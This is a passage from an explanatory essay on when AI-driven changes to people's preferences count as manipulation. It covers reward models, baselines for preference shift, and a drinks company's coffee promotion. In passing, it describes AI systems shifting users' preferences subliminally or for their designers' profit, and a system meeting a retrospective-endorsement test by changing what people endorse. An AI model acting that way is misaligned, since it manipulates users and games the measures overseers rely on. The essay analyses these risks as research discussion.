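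Franklin and colleagues use this second idea to separate permissible change from manipulation, drawing on several existing standards. Under one, influence is manipulative if it bypasses a person's capacity for reflective choice. Another rules out preferences that people can't correctly explain because they were unaware of the process that produced them. Learning and deliberately working on one's own character are acceptable by that standard, while subliminal influence and induced addiction are not. A third is whether the influence serves the person's goals or those of whoever designed it.

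A clearly labeled discount on coffee does fairly well on the first two standards, since workers know about it and can decide whether it is worth taking. Putting coffee at the top of the screen without telling workers does worse. Like the participants in the choice-blindness experiments, workers may sincerely give the wrong reason for liking coffee. Both could fail the third standard if the company chose coffee for its profit margin.

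However, meta-preferences can't settle every case. Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. They also note that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than in calm reflection, so the choice of conditions for reflection depends on the person. Influence can also change meta-preferences. For example, once Mara loves coffee, she may be glad that she does.

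### The case for induced preferences

A rule that always restored the earlier preference would undo much of what people value in education. Children often practice an instrument because a parent makes them, and some come to love music. Therapy and exercise programs can work similarly. Carroll and colleagues point out that influence may be the main purpose of an AI tutor or therapy chatbot, and a system that never changed what its users wanted might be of little use.

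Earlier preferences also have causes. Mara may have liked tea because her parents drank it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites feminist and critical race scholars who argue that inequality shapes what people want from work and how much risk they accept. It also notes that public health programs try to change preferences formed through addiction or misinformation. In such cases, there is little reason to protect a preference just because it came first.

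Kanwal and Tran go further and treat preferences as something people construct through interaction, including with AI. On this view, there may be no finished preference for a reward model to recover. They propose that a system should improve people's well-being within five limits. It should avoid setting a person's immediate wants against her goals and values, and leave her with a life she endorses when she looks back. It should not shift her preferences too far or increase factual errors in the beliefs behind them. When it is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

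The limit on shifting preferences caps the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system and those under a baseline. Suppose the promotion moves Mara steadily away from her baseline by 2 points over 12 months, and the company allows a distance of at most 1 point. The promotion would stay within the limit for six months and then exceed it. A music teacher whose pupil changed at the same rate would exceed it too, unless the baseline were different. Kanwal and Tran accept this and suggest that an AI tutor's baseline could be a human tutor. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing path is harmful.

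The proposal is a theoretical sketch without experiments. It assumes a system can estimate preferences and predict how they will change, and it leaves the baselines and thresholds for others to set. The requirement that people endorse their lives in retrospect has the same weakness as judging by final reward, because a system could meet it by changing what people endorse. The limits on influence and false beliefs would have to prevent that.

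### Why detection does not decide the matter

Carroll and colleagues make this point with a second example. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to work out. While she is tired, she scores being left alone at +10 and a nudge at −100. After a nudge, she has more energy and scores further nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100.

Diana's numbers are the same as Bob's, but many people would want the system to nudge Diana and not to convert Bob. Any rule that uses only the scores and how they change must treat the two cases alike, so it will get one of them wrong by those people's standards. An experiment would not distinguish the cases either, because in both it would show that the system caused the new preference.

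One objection is that the model leaves out important facts, such as whether the conspiracy theories are false and whether exercise is good for Diana. A designer could add these facts, but she would have to decide which ones were relevant, and a record of choices would not contain most of them. Diana might also have had a good reason to rest, in which case the trainer would be overriding her for no benefit.

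### What the drinks company could do

The company can make its decision easier by using different scores for different purposes. When Mara opens the app to order, her current preference is a good guide to what it should show her. When the company decides whether to run another promotion, it can judge the results by the control group's scores. The app then follows people's current preferences, but changing those preferences doesn't raise its score. To maintain the control group, the company would have to keep some workers out of every promotion.

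Subtracting the average effect from everyone's scores would be a mistake. The promotion raised coffee's share from 50% to 55%, and it may have done so by converting one worker in 20 and leaving the rest unchanged. Taking 0.20 off each worker's coffee score would then be too much for 19 out of every 20 workers and too little for the one who was converted.

What the company should do also depends on why the scores changed. If workers discovered that they like coffee, the new scores are better informed than the old ones, and the company should keep them. If workers order coffee only because the app saved their usual drink, the extra orders are weak evidence that they like it, and the company should collect new choices without the saved setting. An acquired taste is the hardest case, because the new preference is real but the promotion created it.

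The company can ask workers in both groups whether they approve of how the promotion changed people. Approval from the promoted group alone proves little, because the promotion may have caused that approval too. If the control group also approves after hearing exactly what the app did, the approval does not depend on having experienced the promotion. This is a rough version of the ParetoUD test, using surveys instead of known reward functions. If 80% of the promoted group approves but only 30% of the control group does, the company still has to decide whose judgment counts.
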